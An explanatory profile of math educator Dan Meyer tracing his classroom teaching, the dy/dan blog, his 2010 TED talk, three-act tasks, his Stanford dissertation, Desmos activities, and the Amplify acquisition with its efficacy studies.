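# Dan Meyer: from high school math teacher to Desmos and Amplify

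## How did Dan Meyer go from teaching algebra to a widely watched TED talk?

Dan Meyer, an American math educator, taught high school math in California for about six years. Many of his students had already failed algebra. He wrote about the work on his blog, dy/dan, which thousands of other teachers followed. In March 2010 he gave a twelve-minute talk in New York, "Math Class Needs a Makeover", which introduced his ideas to people who had never heard of the blog. He later did a doctorate at Stanford and design work at Desmos, which makes a free online graphing calculator. He is now Senior Fellow in Learning Innovation at Amplify, a school curriculum publisher, according to the ASU+GSV Summit's conference biography, *Dan Meyer*.

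Outside math teaching, people know Meyer mainly from the talk. In 2015, *The Man Who Will Save Math*, a profile in The New Republic, called him "the most famous math teacher in America". More recently, he has become a public critic of AI in schools. On the podcast Learning Can't Wait, he argued that most educational technology isolates students, and he writes about the same subject in Mathworlds, the newsletter that succeeded his blog.

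### Florin and San Lorenzo Valley

Meyer wanted to go to film school, but the University of Southern California turned him down, so he studied math at the University of California, Davis. A friend there talked him into interning at a local school for an hour a week, and he stayed on for a postgraduate teaching programme. Loewus (2011) told this story in *Life Equations*, published in Education Week, and quoted Meyer calling his first year in the classroom, at Florin High School in Sacramento, "disastrous". He lectured, then assigned practice problems, and let the class start its homework when he ran out of things to say.

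He was harder on himself nine years later, in the podcast interview Make Math Moments' *Episode #89* (2020). Many of his students were black or Hispanic, he had grown up with no friends who were, and he struggled to relate to them. His training at Davis had included problem-based lessons, but he was not ready to learn from it, so he taught the way his textbook was laid out, with three worked examples and then twenty practice problems.

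Meyer wanted students to see math in the world as he did. He would photograph a menu that charged more for three of an item than for three singles, print the picture in black and white on a transparency, and put it on the overhead projector, but nobody cared. In about his second year, he got a digital projector. He first used it for slides full of text, but soon replaced the words with colour photographs and short videos he edited himself, which gave the class something to talk about before any math appeared. "It was like a dam broke," he said in Edutopia's *Teaching with Visuals*, a profile from his fifth year of teaching. He had begun to carry a camera everywhere.

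By then he was at San Lorenzo Valley High School, near Santa Cruz, teaching remedial algebra to ninth graders. Some had already failed the course once or twice.

Meyer probably began his first teaching job in autumn 2004, since he was still in training at Davis that February, when he set a world record for chaining paperclips. He has said more than once that he taught for six years, which would put his departure in summer 2010, and The New Republic also gives 2010 as the year he left the classroom. He probably did not teach full time in his last year. *A tribute to Dan Meyer*, a post by a fellow teacher and blogger (Belshaw, 2010), reported in January 2010 that Meyer had enrolled for a PhD, put it off to work for Google, and was no longer teaching full time. The biography that TED ran with the talk also mentions the Google job, calling him a "part-time Googler", but describes him as a full-time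 teacher. Loewus still places him at San Lorenzo Valley in March 2010.

### dy/dan

The blog's name, *dy/dan*, is a pun on dy/dx, the calculus notation for a derivative. Meyer almost certainly started it in 2006, although Loewus gives the year as 2004. The library catalogue entry AMSER's *dy/dan* lists him as writing it since 2006. On 26 December 2006, another educator recommended it in Practical Theory's *Math teaching assessment and a new blog to read* (2006) as "a new blog" that readers could catch up on quickly, and told them to start with a post about assessment.

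Meyer wrote about grading, classroom management and graphic design, and increasingly about individual lessons, attaching the photographs and videos so that anyone could teach them. He also posted his failures. Belshaw, who had had "run-ins" with Meyer, admired one post that followed a lesson from Meyer's first idea to a video of him teaching it.

He considered charging for the material but decided to give it all away. He told Loewus that he would love to see a free clearinghouse where teachers uploaded problems of this kind, and that it would let them throw a few stones at the "Goliath" of textbook publishing. Sharing the lessons also had a practical benefit, because readers sent back improved versions. In one series, "What Can You Do With This?", he posted an image with no explanation and predicted that other teachers would have better ideas for it than he did. The first pair of images showed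 licence plates from Costa Rica and California. Edutopia reported that readers turned them into lessons on permutations (how many different plates can a state issue?), air quality and social justice. Because readers could see earlier suggestions, the obvious ideas were soon taken and later readers had to think of less obvious ones.

Meyer's blog had already brought him some attention before the TED talk. In one post, he asked whether to join a supermarket line with one cart holding 19 items or a line with four carts holding five or fewer each. Within weeks, he was discussing the question on *Good Morning America*.

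### "Math Class Needs a Makeover"

Meyer gave the talk at TEDxNYED, an independently organised event licensed by TED. He had tried out an early form of the argument the previous October in a webcast, *How To Save Math Education* (Meyer, 2009), in which he complained that American math classes train students to expect narrow problems with prescribed solutions.

Meyer began *Math class needs a makeover* by dividing school math into computation and reasoning. People forget computation, such as factoring quadratics, but can relearn it easily if their reasoning is sound. Reasoning, which he defined as applying math to the world, is harder to teach, and he wanted students to retain it. He listed five symptoms of teaching it badly: students don't start work on their own, they give up quickly, they have forgotten what they learned three months later, nearly all of them hate word problems, and the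 few who don't are looking for the formula.

He blamed mass-market textbooks. His first example was a physics problem that contained exactly three pieces of information, all of which went into a formula. The exercises after it changed the numbers and referred students back to the sample problem, so a student who could decode the layout could pass the unit without knowing any physics. Meyer argued that problems worth solving come with too much information or too little, and that working out which facts matter is a large part of solving them.

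Meyer then turned to a problem about a ski lift. The textbook showed the slope with a grid, labels and measurements already on it, had students work through a series of small calculations, and asked which section was steepest only at the end. Meyer reversed the order. He started by showing the bare picture and asking which section was steepest, having drawn it so that students could defend two different answers. As they argued, they soon tired of saying "the skier just above the middle" and wanted letters on the picture. To settle the argument they had to decide what "steep" meant, and for that they wanted measurements. Meyer waited until that point to add the grid.

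He did the same to a question about how long a water tank takes to fill. He removed the substeps and dimensions and replaced the drawing with a real tank, first in a photograph and then in a video of the tank filling very slowly. Students got bored and wondered how long it would take, which was the original question. Since everyone has filled something with water, everyone could guess, including students who normally kept quiet because somebody else knew the formula. Meyer wrote their names and guesses on the board. The class then settled on what it needed to know (the volume of the tank and the rate of flow), worked out an answer, and watched the rest of the video to see how close it was.

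Meyer advised teachers to use photographs and video, ask the shortest question they could, let students build the problem, and in general "be less helpful". Teachers adopted the phrase as a motto, but it is easy to misread as an instruction to withdraw help. In *Learning to Be Less Helpful*, Peck (2018), a math educator at the University of Montana, described what happened when he read it roughly that way. He had a calculus worksheet that led students step by step towards the derivative of 2ˣ, which is about 0.69 × 2ˣ. Year after year, students completed the steps, then ignored them and answered x·2ˣ⁻¹, misapplying a rule meant for powers like x². When Peck dropped the worksheet and just put the question on the board, students gave the same wrong answer.

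A better set-up worked. Peck now lets students make the mistake and has them graph their answer against the derivative their calculators produce. The graphs don't match, which puzzles them. He reminds them of the methods they already have, then asks again, and the groups try several approaches. Peck still counts this as being less helpful, since the students do the mathematical thinking, but the lesson took him more planning and includes a short presentation.

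Meyer's evidence for the talk came from his own classroom. He said the difference between the two ways of teaching the ski lift problem had been "obvious in my practice, to me", and he reported that after a semester his students would talk about an unfamiliar problem for three or four minutes longer than at the start of the year. These observations have some value, but he had no comparison class and offered no test results. Other things had also changed along with his teaching methods. He had five more years of experience than when he struggled at Florin, and in 2020 he attributed a good part of his development to learning to care about students as much as he cared about math.

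His students were unusual too. They had done badly under the old approach and, as he told Make Math Moments, needed little persuading to try a new one. Students with good grades to protect take longer to persuade. Even in his own classroom, the results were mixed. For one homework assignment, he showed a clip from the thriller *The Bone Collector* that ended on a dollar bill beside a footprint, and asked students what they could work out from it. Some did well, but he admitted to Edutopia that many lacked the perseverance to finish the problem, even though the lessons were partly meant to build perseverance.

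TED featured the talk on its blog, as Free Technology for Teachers' *Watch This Now* reported the same day. By April 2011 the talk had hundreds of thousands of views, subscribers to Meyer's blog, dy/dan, had doubled from 3,000 to 6,000, and he was booked to speak months ahead. The talk had passed two million views by 2015, and a copy of its page last updated in January 2020 showed 2,804,252. But as early as May 2010, one commenter in the MetaFilter discussion *Teaching and caring are inextricably linked* worried that students raised on concrete problems would run into trouble in fields that need abstract math. Meyer has faced a larger dispute ever since, over whether teachers should explain a method before students attempt the problem.

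### The three-act task

After he left the classroom, Meyer gave lessons like the water-tank one their lasting format. In *The Three Acts Of A Mathematical Story*, a dy/dan post from 11 May 2011, Meyer (2011) compared such a lesson to a film. Act one sets up a conflict with a picture or video and as few words as possible. In act two, students find the information and the math they need. Act three shows what happened and leaves room for a sequel. ASCD's *From answer getters to problem solvers*, for a general audience of teachers, traces the format to that post.

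Meyer has used his paperclip record as an example. In act one, students watch a man linking paperclips very fast and learn that he is trying to break the record for the longest chain made by one person in 24 hours. They all guess whether he will succeed and how long the chain will be. A teachers' guide, Grand Valley State University's *The Three Acts of a Mathematics Lesson*, suggests also asking for a number that is certainly too high and one that is certainly too low, which gets even hesitant students to commit to a range.

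Act two starts with nothing to calculate from, so students have to ask. How long is a paperclip? What was the old record? How many has he linked so far? Someone always wants to know whether he can go to the bathroom. Early in his career Meyer would have treated that as a disruption. He came to see it as a very good question, because breaks bring down the rate. Can anyone help him? (Only a little. Meyer had to link every clip himself, but friends pushed them towards him in groups of three.)

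With a partial count, students can predict the total:

predicted total = clips so far × 24 ÷ hours elapsed

Suppose the count after one hour is 2,400. The prediction for 24 hours is then 57,600 clips. At 1.2 inches per clip, the chain would be 69,120 inches, or 5,760 feet, long. During Meyer's own attempt, friends similarly typed his progress into a spreadsheet that converted clips per second into miles per 24 hours, so he knew when he had passed the old record and roughly how long the chain would be.

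Act three is the result. Guinness World Records' *Longest paperclip chain in 24 hours* gives 54,030 clips and a length of 5,340 feet, just over a mile. That is about 2,251 clips an hour, or one every 1.6 seconds. The prediction from the first hour was nearly 7 per cent too high, and the class has to explain why. He may have got tired or taken bathroom breaks.

The length has a subtler discrepancy. At 1.2 inches per clip, 54,030 clips should make a chain of 5,403 feet, which is 63 feet too long. Guinness also gives the clip size as 3 centimetres, which would make the chain about 5,318 feet, or 22 feet too short. The two sizes differ by about half a millimetre, which adds up to 85 feet over the whole chain. As a sequel, students could work out how long Meyer would need to make a chain as long as a marathon (about 26 days without sleep).

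A textbook version might read, "A man links 2,251 paperclips an hour for 24 hours. If each clip is 1.2 inches long, how many feet long is his chain?" The arithmetic is the same, but the student is given exactly the numbers needed, doesn't have to consider whether a steady pace is a fair assumption, and checks the result against an exact answer in the back of the book.

Readers of the 2011 post had reservations. One, MBP, pointed out that a bare equation can hook a class as well as a video can. His ninth graders had refused to let him move on from a quadratic they didn't yet know how to solve. Another, Karim, doubted that every topic contains a story, citing the order of operations. Meyer replied that he had proposed the format only for "certain mathematical tasks", but he defended the idea of conflict. He wrote that without an agreed order of operations, people get different answers from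 the same expression, which is a conflict even if it isn't a dramatic one.

Karim's other worry was that a new teacher would struggle with act two, and Meyer largely agreed. In the post, he had argued that act two was no longer the biggest part of a teacher's job, now that students could get explanations from Khan Academy's videos and adaptive software. In the comments two days later, he called it "far and away the hardest of the three". He wrote that an expert finds out what the students can already do and asks questions that lead them to the new method, while a novice will lecture. His post gives plenty of advice on how to open and close a lesson, but only "Help them with that" on the quadratics that students will need in the middle.

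## What did he study at Stanford and build at Desmos?

Much of Meyer's work over the next decade dealt with how to get students from a good question to the math that answers it, a part of the lesson his 2011 post had skimmed over. He was a doctoral student in education at Stanford from 2010 to 2015 and also worked at Desmos from 2012.

At first he was more interested in training teachers than in teaching students. In 2011 he told Loewus that all the research he was reading found that the usual workshops for working teachers did little good and had no lasting effect. He wanted to find out how to support teachers online, which he already knew something about from dy/dan. Belshaw had seen Meyer's move away from full-time teaching as a sign that hardly anyone can keep up outstanding teaching for long, though Belshaw was partly talking about himself.

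Meyer accepted so many speaking engagements after his TED talk that, at his first annual review, his advisers suggested he leave the doctoral program and come back when he could concentrate, according to The New Republic. He stayed and got down to work, but kept speaking. By September 2015 he expected to have worked with teachers in every American state.

### Aspirin and headaches

At Stanford, Meyer found a theory that explained why some of his lessons had worked. Guershon Harel, of the University of California, San Diego, argues that students learn a piece of mathematics only if they have an intellectual need for it. Wanting a good grade or a job doesn't count. Fuller, Rabin and Harel (2011) listed five such needs in *Intellectual Need and Problem-Free Activity in the Mathematics Classroom*: to be certain that something is true, to know why it is true, to calculate, to communicate, and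 to organise what one knows. In their account, these needs drove mathematicians to develop the subject.

They also described what happens without one. In an algebra class they observed, a student in a word problem shovels snow for $100 per customer, but cuts everyone's price by $1 for each customer beyond the twentieth. What is the most he can earn? One group correctly found x = 40 and then could not say what it meant. A student thought x was "like the extra money", when it was the number of extra customers. (He should have 60 customers at $60 each, which earns him $3,600.)

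Fuller and colleagues would have asked how many customers he would want. Some students would probably say a thousand, then discover that he would be paying each customer $880 and losing $880,000 in all. They would then have something to explain and a reason to look for a maximum.

Meyer turned this into a question for planning lessons. In *If Math Is The Aspirin, Then How Do You Create The Headache?* (Meyer, 2017), he asked teachers to imagine that they sold aspirin. The best customer is someone in a little pain. People who take the pill only because an authority told them to will lose respect for medicine. So students should run into the limits of an old method before they get a new and more powerful one. He credited the idea to Harel and to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who called the pain "disequilibrium".

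*The Desmos Guide to Building Great (Digital) Math Activities*, which Meyer wrote with Carranza, Danielson and others, presents variables as a way to avoid repeating the same calculation. A teacher who starts by defining x gives students a tool before they have felt any need for it. In the guide's example activity, Picture Perfect, students can either work through dozens of problems with numbers or solve the problem once with algebra. Amplify's *Create a headache*, a later lesson email to teachers, uses simpler arithmetic. Students first calculate a single value, such as 0.79 × 120 = 94.8, then repeat the calculation for other lengths. After enough of these, 0.79x is a relief because it covers every length.

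The headache doesn't have to come from the real world, which is a shift from Meyer's TED talk. By 2017 he was writing that a piece of math may have no point in a particular job but "math has a point in math". This partly answers the early complaint that his approach would leave students unprepared for abstract work.

Harel's principle is plausible, but Fuller and colleagues did not test it. They called their paper theoretical and took their examples from two teachers at one high-performing suburban school. Meyer's dissertation came closer to testing the principle.

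### Functionary

In *Functionary* (Meyer, 2015), Meyer started from a contradiction: the internet connects people, yet students who learn online often report feeling isolated. He designed a lesson on functions and graphs, which students meet as they move from arithmetic to algebra. His main advisers were Jo Boaler and Pamela Grossman.

Students in the Functionary group worked with an online partner, taking turns describing a graph and drawing one. The instruction they received depended on what they turned out to need. The task creates the need to communicate, which is one of the needs Harel describes. If I tell you my graph "goes up and then down", you could draw many different graphs, but if I say it peaks at (3, 5), you know where to put the top.

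Meyer compared this group with two others. A "traditional" group got the lecture-style teaching and computer-marked recall questions that online platforms commonly offered. A "null" group got neither lesson. He tested everyone before and after on how precisely they could describe and draw graphs, and used the first scores to balance the groups.

Students found Functionary significantly more social than the traditional lesson. Both groups that Meyer taught learned a significant amount, but neither learned significantly more than the other. The number of Functionary students who used a correct coordinate when describing a graph rose significantly, and the other groups made no comparable gain. He also reported that students had trouble adopting conventional mathematical notation.

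He gave his blog readers a more favorable summary in *Dan Meyer's Dissertation* (Meyer, 2015). He explained that he had taken recommendations from research on online learning and on math education, asked Desmos to combine them in one lesson, and spent a year piloting and revising it. He added, "Both conditions learned. The Desmos lesson learned more." The abstract he linked to doesn't support the last sentence as written. Perhaps the Functionary group's average gain was larger but within the range of chance, or perhaps he had the coordinates in mind. Either way, a reader of the blog would wrongly conclude that the new lesson had outperformed the old one. The New Republic similarly claimed that the dissertation shows how conversation between students can improve comprehension.

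The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two lessons were equally good, since a study can be too small to detect a modest advantage. But the test favored Functionary, because it measured describing and drawing graphs, which Functionary's students had spent the lesson doing. Harel's theory would predict the gain in coordinates, although this was only one of several elements of precision. It is also hard to tell what caused the gain, because the two lessons differed in the partner, the task and the timing of the instruction.

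Students seem to have learned about as much from a more sociable lesson. The sociability is worthwhile, particularly if it makes them more willing to attend the next lesson, which the study didn't test.

### Shooting a man out of a cannon

Desmos, a San Francisco startup, made its money by licensing its calculator to curriculum and testing companies, and the fees paid for Meyer's work on lessons, according to KQED MindShift's *Could This Digital Math Tool Change Instruction For the Better?* Meyer joined part time in 2012 and full time in 2015, as chief academic officer, according to MIT's *Meet the Speakers*. That summer he wrote that he needed a question to carry him through his thirties and had chosen "What does the math textbook of the future look like?"

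Meyer's early work with Desmos included Function Carnival, which he developed with Christopher Danielson, another math educator. EdSurge (2014) announced it in March of that year. Desmos' *Why We Made Function Carnival* describes two common mistakes it addresses: students confuse a quantity with its rate of change, and they read graphs as pictures. If two cars' graphs cross at the four-hour mark, for example, students may think the cars have crashed.

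A teacher's account, *So today in Maths class we are going to shoot a man* (2015), follows the activity through one class. The class opened with an animation, about ten seconds long, in which a cannon fires a little man in a green jumpsuit straight up, he starts to fall, and a parachute slows him down. The teacher offered no explanation and asked who wanted to see it again, and every hand went up.

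The students then opened the activity on their laptops and tried to graph the man's height over time. They could drag a slider through the flight, plot points and join them up. When they pressed play, the animation ran again with a second man, who moved as their graph described. If the graph was too steep, he shot ahead of the original. If the line doubled back, so that it had two heights at one time, two men appeared. Students could see roughly where their graph was wrong, then erase that piece and redraw it.

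On the next screen, students saw a graph with errors and wrote down what was wrong. They then graphed the distance a bumper car travels and the height of a Ferris wheel carriage, with similar discussion questions. In the last tasks, they went back to the cannon man and then on to a roller coaster, but graphed speed instead of height. The strongest students tended to say they already knew it all, but everyone had to think again about speed.

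Meanwhile the teacher had a dashboard with a thumbnail of each student's graph and filters for common problems, such as holes in the line. It helped the teacher pick out students who typed silly comments because they were too embarrassed to ask for help. The teacher still missed some written answers during the lesson, but found misconceptions in them later that day and started the next class with those. For homework, students graphed something from their own lives, and one chose hunger over 24 hours.

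In a three-act task the whole class waits for one ending, but in Function Carnival each student can see the result of an idea within seconds, as often as they like. In an interview for *Spotlight on the Profession*, published by the Canadian teachers' society SMTS, Meyer explained that students can graph a plane's flight from a textbook, but a computer can also show them the flight their graph describes.

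Desmos later made it a rule for its designers to use computers to "interpret rather than evaluate" wherever possible (Desmos, 2021). The cannon man's double follows the graph and never tells a student "wrong".

When results are instant, students can fiddle with a graph until it works without thinking about it. The earlier guide notes this risk and recommends delaying feedback briefly, asking students for a prediction, and letting them check it on a later screen.

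Pomegraphit, an activity Meyer described in *Friday Fave for June 9*, handles feedback more cleverly. Students place fruit on a plane with no grid or numbers, according to how tasty and how easy to eat each one is. No answer is wrong, since somebody may really find grapes difficult, so students first tick boxes for tasty and easy, and the activity compares their graphs with those answers. If a student ticks "tasty" for a fruit and then graphs it as disgusting, the next screen shows that the two disagree and lets the student resolve it. The teacher can then combine everyone's graphs and ask which fruit is the most controversial in the room.

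Meyer's approach differed from most educational software at that last step. Adaptive programs give each student a sequence of problems, mark the answers and choose what comes next. Meyer complained that they "have no concept of the student in relationship to other students". Desmos showed students three classmates' answers as soon as they had submitted their own, unless the teacher turned the feature off. It also asked for sketches and written explanations that a computer couldn't easily grade, assuming that a knowledgeable teacher was in the room to read them. By 2017 he was publicly challenging personalised learning. Madda (2017), in *Questioning the Core Assumptions of Personalized Learning With Math Blogger Dan Meyer*, reported that he had responded on Twitter to an article about problems with one such programme in Fulton County's schools.

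Desmos also let teachers build their own activities. According to the Desmos blog, teachers uploaded thousands, and Meyer, Danielson and Michael Fenton reviewed them and polished the best. Teachers could also use the same tool to make ordinary worksheets.

Teachers interviewed by KQED MindShift were enthusiastic. Audrey McLaren, who taught rural students in Quebec entirely online, estimated that about 10 per cent of students speak up in a normal class, whereas on Desmos all of them had to show some thinking. She had used the activities for only a few months and had no data on achievement. Functionary is therefore the best evidence for this kind of lesson, and it found no difference in overall learning.

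### "When should we explain"

Desmos's lessons rest on constructivism, the theory that learners build knowledge themselves from experience. Supporters of explicit instruction, in which the teacher explains and demonstrates a method before students practise it, think this is the wrong way to teach beginners. *Common Misconceptions*, on the website of one such group, The Science of Math, lists the belief that students are more likely to remember what they have "discovered".

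Greg Ashman teaches physics and math in Ballarat, Australia, and has written a book on explicit teaching, according to his contributor page, Education Next's *Greg Ashman*. In September 2015 he criticized Meyer in a post called "What's wrong with Dan Meyer's TED talk?", which Lovely quotes in *Reflective Writing #6*. Ashman argues that working memory can hold only a few things at a time. On this view, an expert can look at a bare photograph of a ski slope and know what to ignore, but a novice needs the structure that a textbook provides, including the labels and substeps that Meyer deleted.

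Meyer answered the critics by telling The New Republic, "The question is not should we explain, but when should we explain." In his view, the teacher should explain after students have seen why a tool is needed, found that their expectations fail, or tried an informal method of their own. He dismissed the critics as ideologues who react whenever they see anything other than clear explanation.

This answers the crudest objection, that children can't be expected to rediscover thousands of years of mathematics, since Meyer doesn't expect them to. But it doesn't answer Ashman's, because Ashman and two colleagues have run experiments on when to explain. In *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, they taught light energy efficiency to Year 5 pupils, who are about ten. All the pupils got an explanation and tried problems, in an order the researchers assigned at random.

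In the first experiment, with 64 pupils, those who heard the explanation first did better on problems like the ones in the lesson, and the two groups did equally well on less familiar problems. The second experiment, with 71 pupils, used material with more interdependent parts to keep in mind at once. This time the pupils who heard the explanation first did better on both kinds of problem.

These were small experiments on science lessons, and other researchers have got the opposite result. Chen and Kalyuga (2019), in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first*, reviewed both sets of studies. Research on "productive failure", in which students struggle with a problem before being taught, points to long-term benefits from starting with the problem, while research in Ashman's tradition consistently favours starting with the explanation.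 Chen and Kalyuga suggested that the better order may depend on factors such as how many elements a student has to keep in mind at once. Zhang and Sweller (2024), in *Instructional sequences in science teaching*, add that this number depends partly on the student, since material that overwhelms a beginner may be simple for someone who knows the subject.

If that is right, Meyer's headaches are probably safe. Multiplying by 0.79 several times uses only arithmetic students already know, takes a few minutes, and leads straight to the explanation. The risk is greater when students have to work out the new method themselves.

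Central Park, another Desmos activity, asks them to do both. In Desmos' *Central Park*, students begin by dragging three dividers into place to make four equal parking spaces. Cars drive in if the spaces are right, and scrape their fenders if they are too narrow. Then the size of the lot changes, the dividers get wider, and the number of spaces changes too. Students move from judging by eye to calculating, and finally they write one expression that works for many different lots, as Desmos Classroom's *Central Park* explains. The expression they are after is:

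width of a space = (width of lot − number of dividers × width of a divider) ÷ (number of dividers + 1)

Suppose the lot is 42 feet wide and has three dividers, each 2 feet wide. The dividers take up 6 feet, which leaves 36 feet for four spaces of 9 feet each. A student who divides by three instead of four gets spaces of 12 feet, and the lot is full after three cars. The student can see immediately that the answer is wrong, but to understand why, they have to keep track of the lot, the dividers and the spaces at the same time, which is the kind of load that worries Ashman.

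One teacher tried it with advanced algebra students, many of them only in ninth grade, and wrote about it in *Central Park via Desmos* (2014). The whole class was engaged, and many finished within 20 minutes. A few got stuck on the last expression. They forgot to multiply the number of dividers by their width, or didn't see that they had to divide by one more than the number of dividers. They deleted the whole expression instead of adjusting it. The teacher suggested going back to the problems with numbers and writing out the steps, but they were reluctant. The teacher resolved to prepare follow-up problems before using the activity again.

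So the lesson worked for most of these students, who were already good at algebra, but not for those who most needed an explanation. A class like the one Meyer used to teach, full of students who had failed algebra, might well have had more students who needed one. He and his colleagues advised designers to keep on-screen explanations short and put the rest in a note for the teacher, who can connect the math to what a particular student is thinking. The teacher still has to notice who is stuck and decide when to step in, which Meyer had long admitted was the hardest part.

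## What moved to Amplify, and what has he done there?

Desmos's free activities supplemented a school's textbook. A teacher could run Function Carnival on Tuesday and go back to the textbook on Wednesday, but its lessons didn't build on what students had worked out the day before. Desmos had to make a whole course to answer Meyer's question about the textbook of the future. It began with middle school (grades 6 to 8, ages about 11 to 14).

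Desmos adapted a course that Illustrative Mathematics wrote and Open Up Resources published under an open licence, which let anyone revise and resell it. The original already had students solve and discuss problems before the teacher pulled their ideas together. Desmos kept some lessons on paper and rebuilt others for the computer. In Turtle Time Trials, for example, students watch a turtle cross a beach and sketch its distance from the water over time, much as they had graphed the man shot out of the cannon.

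Teachers who tried Desmos Math liked it. In surveys that Desmos ran, 97 per cent agreed that their students found it engaging, compared with 34 per cent for their previous curriculum. Students in an early pilot were less enthusiastic, though the share who agreed that the lessons helped them learn math rose from a little over 40 per cent with the printed original to a little under 60 per cent with the Desmos version. These surveys did not measure what students had learned.

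Schools had to pay for the curriculum, but Desmos promised teachers that it would "never charge you for something you're using for free today".

### The 2022 sale

Amplify had also been using Desmos technology to build its own curriculum from the same Illustrative Mathematics materials, and the two companies had worked closely for two years. Amplify (2022) announced on 18 May that it had bought Desmos's curriculum and teaching technology. The purchase included Desmos Math, the free activities, and Activity Builder, the tool teachers used to make their own activities. The staff who worked on them also moved to Amplify.

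The calculators went to Desmos Studio, not Amplify. Desmos Studio is an independent company under Eli Luberoff, who had founded and run Desmos. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Like the old Desmos, it gives the calculators away to teachers and students and pays for them with licence fees. Kuykendall reported in *Amplify Acquires Desmos' Math Curriculum; Desmos Calculators to Spin Off, Remain Free* that neither side disclosed the terms of the sale to Amplify.

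Desmos split in two, and Amplify bought one of the parts rather than merging with the whole company. Amplify then combined its own curriculum with Desmos's to make Amplify Desmos Math, which now runs from kindergarten to grade 12. The names are confusing because Desmos Studio owns the Desmos trademark, and other publishers also advertise that they have "Desmos". According to Amplify, those publishers mean that they have licensed the calculators and the geometry tool.

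In its own announcement, Desmos told users that "everything that is free will remain free, now and always". Audrey Watters, a longtime critic of educational technology and a friend of Luberoff's, wrote on her site, Hack Education, in June 2022 that she had been dreading a sale. For years she had answered "Desmos" when people asked if there was any educational technology she liked. She loved the free calculator for undercutting graphing calculators that cost more than $100, and she admired the company for not selling itself on speed and efficiency. Now she had no answer, and she announced that she was leaving the field, partly because of the sale. She said the deal might still be good for users and suggested checking back in a few years.

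Four years later, the promise about prices has held. The calculators are free for individual use. Desmos Classroom, the activity platform, became Amplify Classroom in June 2025, when Amplify added science and literacy. Hundreds of lessons there are still free, as are Activity Builder and old favourites such as Marbleslides. School districts pay for Amplify Desmos Math.

Watters cared more about the company's culture, which is harder to check. She had praised Desmos for never designing for metrics that please investors. Amplify now advertises on its *Our research* page that proficiency in the early grades at one Illinois school grew 34 per cent in a year. But Desmos was publishing flattering survey charts before the sale, so Amplify isn't solely to blame for this kind of promotion.

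### Ratings and test scores

EdReports, whose teams of educators spend months reviewing a curriculum, found in *Desmos Math 6-8* (2022) that the materials met expectations in all three areas: focus on the right content in a coherent order; balance among understanding, skills and applications; and usability for teachers. Amplify (2026) announced in February that Amplify Desmos Math had also met expectations in all three areas from kindergarten to grade 8, under revised and stricter criteria. By then more than 23,000 teachers were using it with over a million students.

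The reviewers found a weakness in the program's support for students who are still learning English. EdReports' *Amplify Desmos Math 3rd-5th Grade Report Overview* (2026) gave the program 16 of 24 points for helping these students participate fully in lessons, and none of the five points for assessment. EdReports scores this support separately, so the low scores did not affect the main rating.

The curriculum keeps Meyer's preferred order of teaching. Its program guide, quoted in EdReports' *Amplify Desmos Math 6th to 8th Grade* (2026), describes asking students for their own ideas "before presenting more formal mathematics". The reviewers gave the curriculum full marks for developing understanding and for practice in procedures. But they judged the materials, not students' results, so the rating isn't evidence for or against Ashman's view that beginners should hear the explanation first.

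WestEd, a nonprofit research organisation, used test scores to compare math achievement in 2021–22 at about 150 schools that used Desmos Math and about 750 similar schools that didn't, in nine states. Average achievement was significantly higher in the Desmos schools. Amplify announced the result in March 2023 in *New efficacy study finds Desmos Math 6-8 significantly improves student learning outcomes*.

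Amplify gave no effect size in the announcement and did not name a funder. Amplify's *WestEd study* (2023), a flyer for schools, has a chart of average scores in 2018 and 2022 but no figure for the gap between the two groups. This omission is serious because even a small difference can be statistically significant with almost 900 schools, and a district choosing a curriculum needs to know how much students might gain.

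The study also can't show that Desmos Math caused the difference. Researchers can match schools only on what they can measure, and a school that chooses a new curriculum may also have a more energetic math department. The pandemic also fell between the two years on Amplify's chart. In the announcement, Amplify quoted Kirk Walters of WestEd as saying that further research "could determine the causal effects of the program", which he thought might be larger if schools used it under ideal conditions. The flyer contains the stronger claim that using the curriculum "resulted in" higher achievement.

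Meyer also overreached when he said the results "validate the power of teachers putting student ideas at the center of instruction". Schools that bought Desmos Math got new lessons, practice problems, software and a coach. The study compared that whole package with whatever the other schools were using, so it can't isolate the effect of centering student ideas, the part Meyer cares about most.

A later WestEd study, *Impact of the Illustrative Math Curriculum on Math Achievement* (Khanani, Zabala and colleagues, 2025), gives some reason for caution. It followed 71 Massachusetts schools that adopted the course on which Desmos Math is based and compared them with similar schools using other highly rated curricula. On average, the adopters did no better.

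The average combines early and late adopters, whose results differed. By the third year, the 19 schools that started before the pandemic were 0.39 standard deviations ahead of their comparison schools, which is a large difference. Their own scores had stayed about the same while the comparison schools' scores fell. The 52 schools that started later were slightly behind their comparison schools in all three years, but by amounts that could easily be chance. Khanani and colleagues suspect that the pandemic disrupted teachers' training. They also warn that most of the schools were in small, fairly well-off suburban districts.

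Desmos changed the lessons a good deal, so these results don't carry over directly. Still, the Massachusetts study was a harder test than the 2023 study, because every comparison school had a well-rated curriculum. Amplify described the 2023 comparison schools only as similar schools that did not use Desmos Math, so some may have had weak materials.

The closest thing to a later study of Amplify Desmos Math itself took place in New York City, where teachers in 29 schools used its digital lessons alongside their usual curriculum. NYU Steinhardt ran the project in partnership with Amplify and with support from the Gates Foundation. Students and teachers said the lessons helped with understanding and got students working together. But the researchers found no consistent link between how much a class used the lessons and how much its students grew in engagement, enjoyment, belonging or seeing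 themselves as math learners. They thought heavier use might help. The 2023 WestEd study, which covers the older middle school program, is still the only one Amplify's research page lists as evidence of efficacy.

### Vice president, podcaster and visiting teacher

Meyer did not remain chief academic officer after the sale; Jason Zimba has that job at Amplify. In March 2023, Meyer was "dean of research" for Desmos Classroom. Amplify's *Foundational research* (2024) lists him as Vice President of User Growth, a title software companies usually give to someone in charge of getting more people to use a product. The EdTechnical podcast episode *Adding It Up* lists him as Vice President of Teacher Growth.

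Meyer was still a vice president in March 2026, when Hess (2026), in *Why AI Hasn't Transformed Math Instruction (and Probably Won't)*, described Meyer's job as overseeing how Amplify's curriculum and technology work for students and teachers. He probably became Senior Fellow in Learning Innovation later, though the ASU+GSV Summit biography that gives this title is undated. It describes similar work, focused on teacher effectiveness and student learning across all of Amplify's products.

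Meyer also hosted Amplify's podcast Math Teacher Lounge with Bethany Lockhart Johnson, an elementary school teacher and author. He probably started before the sale, since his host biography for the podcast still lists his job at Desmos. The two were still hosting it together in *Season 6, Episode 6*.

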